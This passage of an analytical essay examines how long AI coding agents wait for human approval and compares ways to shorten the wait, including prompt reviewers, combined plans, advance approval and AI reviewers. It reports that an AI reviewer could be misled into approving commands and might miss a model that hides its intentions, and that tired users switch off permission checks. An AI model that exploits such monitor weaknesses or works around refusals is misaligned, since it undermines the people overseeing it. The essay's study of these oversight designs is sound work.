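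This gives more reason to doubt the report's broad claims about the future of work than the 80% figure. Usage logs can record idle time directly, and saying that agents sit idle for most of a session would not obviously help sell them. The rule for counting abandoned sessions could distort the figure more than any wish to impress investors.

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of Anthropic's internal data. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it plans to embed independent evaluators to monitor key metrics. It proposes three areas to measure, which are how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company allocates computing power. The time people take to answer an agent would fit under oversight, but it isn't one of the main measures.

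Even an accurate figure may not apply to other companies. One Anthropic employee described "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything, which probably leads people to open more sessions than they can attend to. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews about work at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI, so some of these companies may come to work more like Anthropic. But three of the four researchers who conducted the October study also conducted this one, and interviews are a poor way to measure how many minutes an agent waits.

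## What would shorten a blocked agent's wait

Removing human approval would stop agents from waiting for it, but answering them sooner can save most of the same time. Suppose an agent has two hours of work to do and stops for approval four times along the way. Each time, it waits two hours for a reviewer, who then takes 10 minutes to decide. In minutes, the task takes

120 + 4 × (120 + 10) = 640

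Waiting for a reviewer is 75% of this, the agent's own work is 19% and reviewing is 6%.

| Change | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 640 min | n/a |
| Reviewer approves without reading | 600 min | 40 min |
| Agent works ten times as fast | 532 min | 108 min |
| One combined approval | 250 min | 390 min |
| Reviewer starts within 10 minutes | 200 min | 440 min |
| One combined approval, started within 10 minutes | 140 min | 500 min |
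| No approval | 120 min | 520 min |

The total for combined approval holds only if one 10-minute review can cover all four requests. If the combined review took as long as the four separate reviews, the total would be 280 minutes, still less than half the original.

### Why a faster agent barely helps

The small gain from a faster agent is an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. Speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to that part's share of the total. If a part takes up a fraction f of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

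1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. Here f is 0.1875 and s is 10, so the task finishes only 1.2 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast agent would need 520 minutes.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to work that people share with AI agents, where the part that needs human thought limits how much adding agents can help. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to chip design. If writing a design takes a fifth of the total time, a tool that writes 20 times as fast makes the whole job only 1.235 times as fast.

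The law assumes that everything else stays the same, so a faster agent may save even less time than it predicts. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that finishing work sooner has no effect if the work was already done before a scheduled review. For instance, a reviewer might open requests only at 9:00, 11:00, 13:00 and 15:00. An agent that gets an answer at 9:10 then waits until 11:00 for its next review, whether the work in between takes 30 minutes or 3.

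### Long waits and the case for removing review

Prompt review saves 440 of the 520 minutes that abolishing review would save, or 85%. So even if an agent spends most of its time waiting, that isn't enough to show that people should stop approving its actions, since they may just need to answer sooner.

The 85% is the reduction in the wait divided by the total delay per approval, (120 − 10) / (120 + 10). It doesn't depend on the agent's speed or the number of approvals, so it can stay the same after even prompt reviews have become far too slow.

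| Case | Slow review | Prompt review | No review | Prompt review compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 640 min | 200 min | 120 min | 1.7 times as long |
| Agent ten times as fast | 532 min | 92 min | 12 min | 7.7 times as long |
| 40 approvals instead of 4 | 5,320 min | 920 min | 120 min | 7.7 times as long |

With a much faster agent, approvals take up 80 of the 92 minutes even when the reviewer responds promptly. With 40 approvals, the reviewer must spend 400 minutes checking two hours of the agent's work. In both cases the team needs fewer or shorter reviews, because answering sooner won't be enough.

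Prompt review also recovers less of the time if the waits are shorter to begin with. *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (2026) uses 30 minutes as a reference wait for approving agents' actions, based partly on how long people take to answer email. With 30-minute waits, the task would take 280 minutes, and prompt review would save only half as much time as abolishing review.

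A reviewer who gets too many requests can't answer them promptly. If each agent works for 30 minutes between requests and each review takes 10, one reviewer can keep up with at most four agents, even if their requests never overlap. If the agents were ten times as fast, a single agent would work for only 3 minutes between requests and need the reviewer for 10 of every 13 minutes.

Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, describes open-source projects where changes arrive faster than anyone can review them, and the backlog grows until many are too out of date to merge. As an example of a remedy, Ronacher cites a project that automatically closes pull requests from anyone not already trusted. But Ronacher doesn't think people can leave the process altogether, because somebody has to be accountable for the code.

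### Eight remedies

The table applies each remedy to the original example on its own. The totals depend heavily on the assumptions.

| Remedy | What it cuts | Assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-duty reviewer | Waiting due to absence | Review starts within 10 minutes | 200 min |
| Pooled queue | Waiting due to congestion | Two reviewers, each busy 92% of the time, share one queue | 390 min |
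| Named assignment | Waiting while nobody takes responsibility | Same 11.6% reduction as in Meta's trial | 580 min |
| Reminder | Waiting after the reminder | Reminder after 30 minutes, review 10 minutes later | 320 min |
| Combined request | Number of waits and reviews | One 10-minute review | 250 min |
| Advance approval of low-risk actions | Number of waits and reviews | Covers three of the four actions | 250 min |
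| Clearer summary | Active review time | Reviews take half as long | 620 min |
| AI pre-review | Active review time and repeated rounds | Reviews take half as long, and the AI's check adds no time | 620 min |

### Getting an answer sooner

Apparently no one has published a test of on-duty reviewers or pooled queues for AI agents. The case for them rests on queueing models like the one Besanson uses, which assume any free reviewer can take the next request. That may be unrealistic for a blocked agent, which is usually waiting for the person who gave it the task. A colleague could approve a routine command but might not know which of two designs that person wanted.

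The evidence for named assignment and reminders comes from Meta's trials on human code review, so applying it to agents is extrapolation. Meta sent reminders after 24 hours without action, so none would have gone out in this example.

Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends naming a person as the owner of each part of a codebase and requiring that owner's approval, so that a human, not a bot, approves each change. Naming owners might also make it clear who should respond, but the guidance gives no evidence on whether it speeds up approval. If the owner is away and has no deputy, the wait could get longer.

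### Asking less often

An agent can combine its requests only if it knows in advance what it will need. One way to combine them is to ask a person to approve a plan. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests for permission. This difference suggests that approving one plan could be a better use of a reviewer's time than approving many separate commands. It doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, because plans also leave more room for disagreement than routine commands. The agent would still have to ask again if it ran into something the plan didn't cover.

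Advance approval works best with narrow rules. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide to the company's Codex agent, recommends allowing specific commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests. A rule that allows every Python command would let the agent do almost anything.

People who get tired of approving requests may give up much more control than this. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Codex users who switch to a mode with no enforced restrictions. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Long or frequent waits can therefore make an agent less safe as well as slower.

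At Meta, people can approve a code transformation once if fixed rules fully determine what it does, and Adams and colleagues report that the resulting changes then need no separate review. RADAR also lets authors merge some low-risk changes immediately and get a human review afterwards. Reviewing after the merge removes the wait from the task but leaves the reviewer with the same amount of work, and it suits only changes that are easy to undo.

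The best evidence from agents is about using a second AI to decide on requests as they come up. Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can use, and it has to ask before going outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted the user. The AI reviewer approved 713 of these and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

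Overall, Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often with the AI reviewer. They don't report how long the stops lasted, so the time saved is unknown. If each stop had lasted one minute, the 720 stops would have taken 12 hours, and the remaining three would have taken 3 minutes.

Anthropic offers a similar automatic check, called auto mode. Among its business customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests than others. That difference may overstate the benefit, because people who choose auto mode may already be heavier users.

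An agent can also avoid some requests by taking the approval rules into account when it plans. Besanson argues that when reviewers are overloaded, halving requests this way can help more than adding staff. The 640-minute example supports this, but only by a small margin. If congestion causes the two-hour wait, the reviewer must be busy about 92% of the time. A second reviewer would cut the average wait to about 3 minutes and the task to 171 minutes. Halving all agents' requests would leave an average wait of about 9 minutes, but this agent would stop only twice, so its task would take 157 minutes.

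*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that uses risk to decide whether a change needs approval from two people, one person, or nobody. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the change's author. It tracks how long each change waits for a person, and checks that reverts and incidents don't increase.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. The team doesn't publish its waiting times, and it also improved its automated checks, so these results don't show how much the risk tiers helped. In November 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Ship, which can approve pull requests that a team's policy allows, so other companies can now try something similar.

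### Making each review easier

In the example, reviews take up only 40 minutes, so making them easier can't save much time unless it also shortens the queue or prevents another round. If one of the four requests had gone back for changes, the second round would have added 130 minutes plus the time to make the repair. Preventing that round would save more than three times as much time as approving everything without reading it.

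*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents and found that descriptions with more headings and lists were associated with faster responses and completion. But this is a comparison between agents, and people also give them different tasks. Only Codex often used headings and lists, and its pull requests took a median of about one minute from creation to completion. Merges without review probably explain most of that speed.

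The choice of agent accounted for only about 2% of the variation in time to first comment. Clearer summaries may well save reading time, but this study is weak evidence that they make reviewers start sooner.

AI review can find faults before a person looks at the code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 54% of the company's pull requests received substantive comments after it introduced AI review, up from 16% before. A person still had to approve each pull request, and Anthropic doesn't report the effect on waiting time.

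An agent can also make the changes a reviewer asks for. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, writes that authors on the Claude Code team often return to a pull request to find that an agent has already dealt with the comments. This saves the author time but doesn't shorten the wait for the reviewer.

### What a prompt reviewer costs

A reviewer who always responds quickly can't be busy all the time. In the simple queueing model with random arrivals and 10-minute reviews, the average wait is 10 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time. The four reviews in the example take 40 minutes, so the company also pays for 40 minutes when the reviewer is available but not reviewing. In return, the agent finishes 440 minutes sooner. The company gains if finishing an hour earlier is worth more than about five and a half minutes of the reviewer's time.

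Pooling reviewers reduces the spare time needed to keep reviews prompt. Two reviewers who share a queue can each be busy 71% of the time with the same average wait, which cuts spare time from 40 minutes per task to about 17.

The reviewer can use the spare time for other work, but that work will suffer from interruptions. Osmani says that small tasks after opening a pull request distract developers from focused work, but doesn't measure the effect. If the reviewer needs 15 minutes to get back into their own work after each approval, the four approvals take an extra hour, while one combined approval would take an extra 15 minutes. Taking turns on duty would also let the rest of the team work undisturbed.

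Some agents' work isn't urgent enough to justify shortening the wait. In a survey reported in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no set limit. These figures describe how quickly an agent must respond, not how long it can wait for approval. But if nobody needs the result until tomorrow, a two-hour wait may not matter.

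### Whether fast approval becomes careless

A reviewer can answer sooner without reading faster. In the 200-minute version of the example, the reviewer still spends 10 minutes on each request, and all of the time saved comes from a shorter wait. A large number of requests is probably a greater danger than faster answers. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

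Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the testers' decisions would have raised this only to 89.6%, because they caught six commands that auto mode missed. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Still, this result is a much better reason to remove human approval of individual commands than the length of the wait is. It doesn't apply to plans, where users' frequent rejections suggest that their judgement matters.

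AI reviewers have limits too. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of test actions in which an agent went further than it should have, such as by deleting something irreversibly. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead it into approving commands. They warn that it can't be relied on to catch a model that hides its intentions, because the model's request might look harmless.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people approve everything as a formality, an agent is in practice more autonomous than its settings suggest. It recommends measuring how often reviewers edit or reject requests. Both it and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommend testing reviewers with deliberate errors.

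### When nobody answers

A safe default is what the system does if a deadline passes without an answer. It is chosen so that a missing reviewer can't cause serious harm. For a purchase or a deletion, the default is usually to refuse. Besanson points out that if the system went ahead instead, human oversight would stop working whenever reviewers were overloaded.

Refusing isn't always safe, though, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable. It would be better to ask before starting, or to have a way to undo the steps taken. Going ahead can be a reasonable default for low-risk changes that are easy to reverse. At Meta, changes from automated sources that pass RADAR's checks go into the codebase after a set delay unless a person rejects them first.

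A blocked agent may also be able to do other work while it waits. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the pending request, lets the agent carry on with other tasks and resumes the original one when a decision arrives. In the 640-minute example, the waits could overlap if none of the agent's later work depended on the earlier approvals. The agent could finish its two hours of work without stopping and get the last approval within 130 minutes of finishing. The total would be at most 250 minutes, even though each request waited as long as before.

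If the action is essential, the agent needs another way to complete the task. When the AI reviewer in Codex times out, the Codex agent receives a message that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. After a refusal, the agent has to find a safer alternative or ask the user, and three refusals in a row end its turn. Claude Code goes back to asking a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

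Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals. Even so, a task with several essential approvals would often have to wait for a person. If the agent in the example had an even chance of finding an alternative after each refusal, independently of the others, it would get past all four refusals in only one task out of 16.
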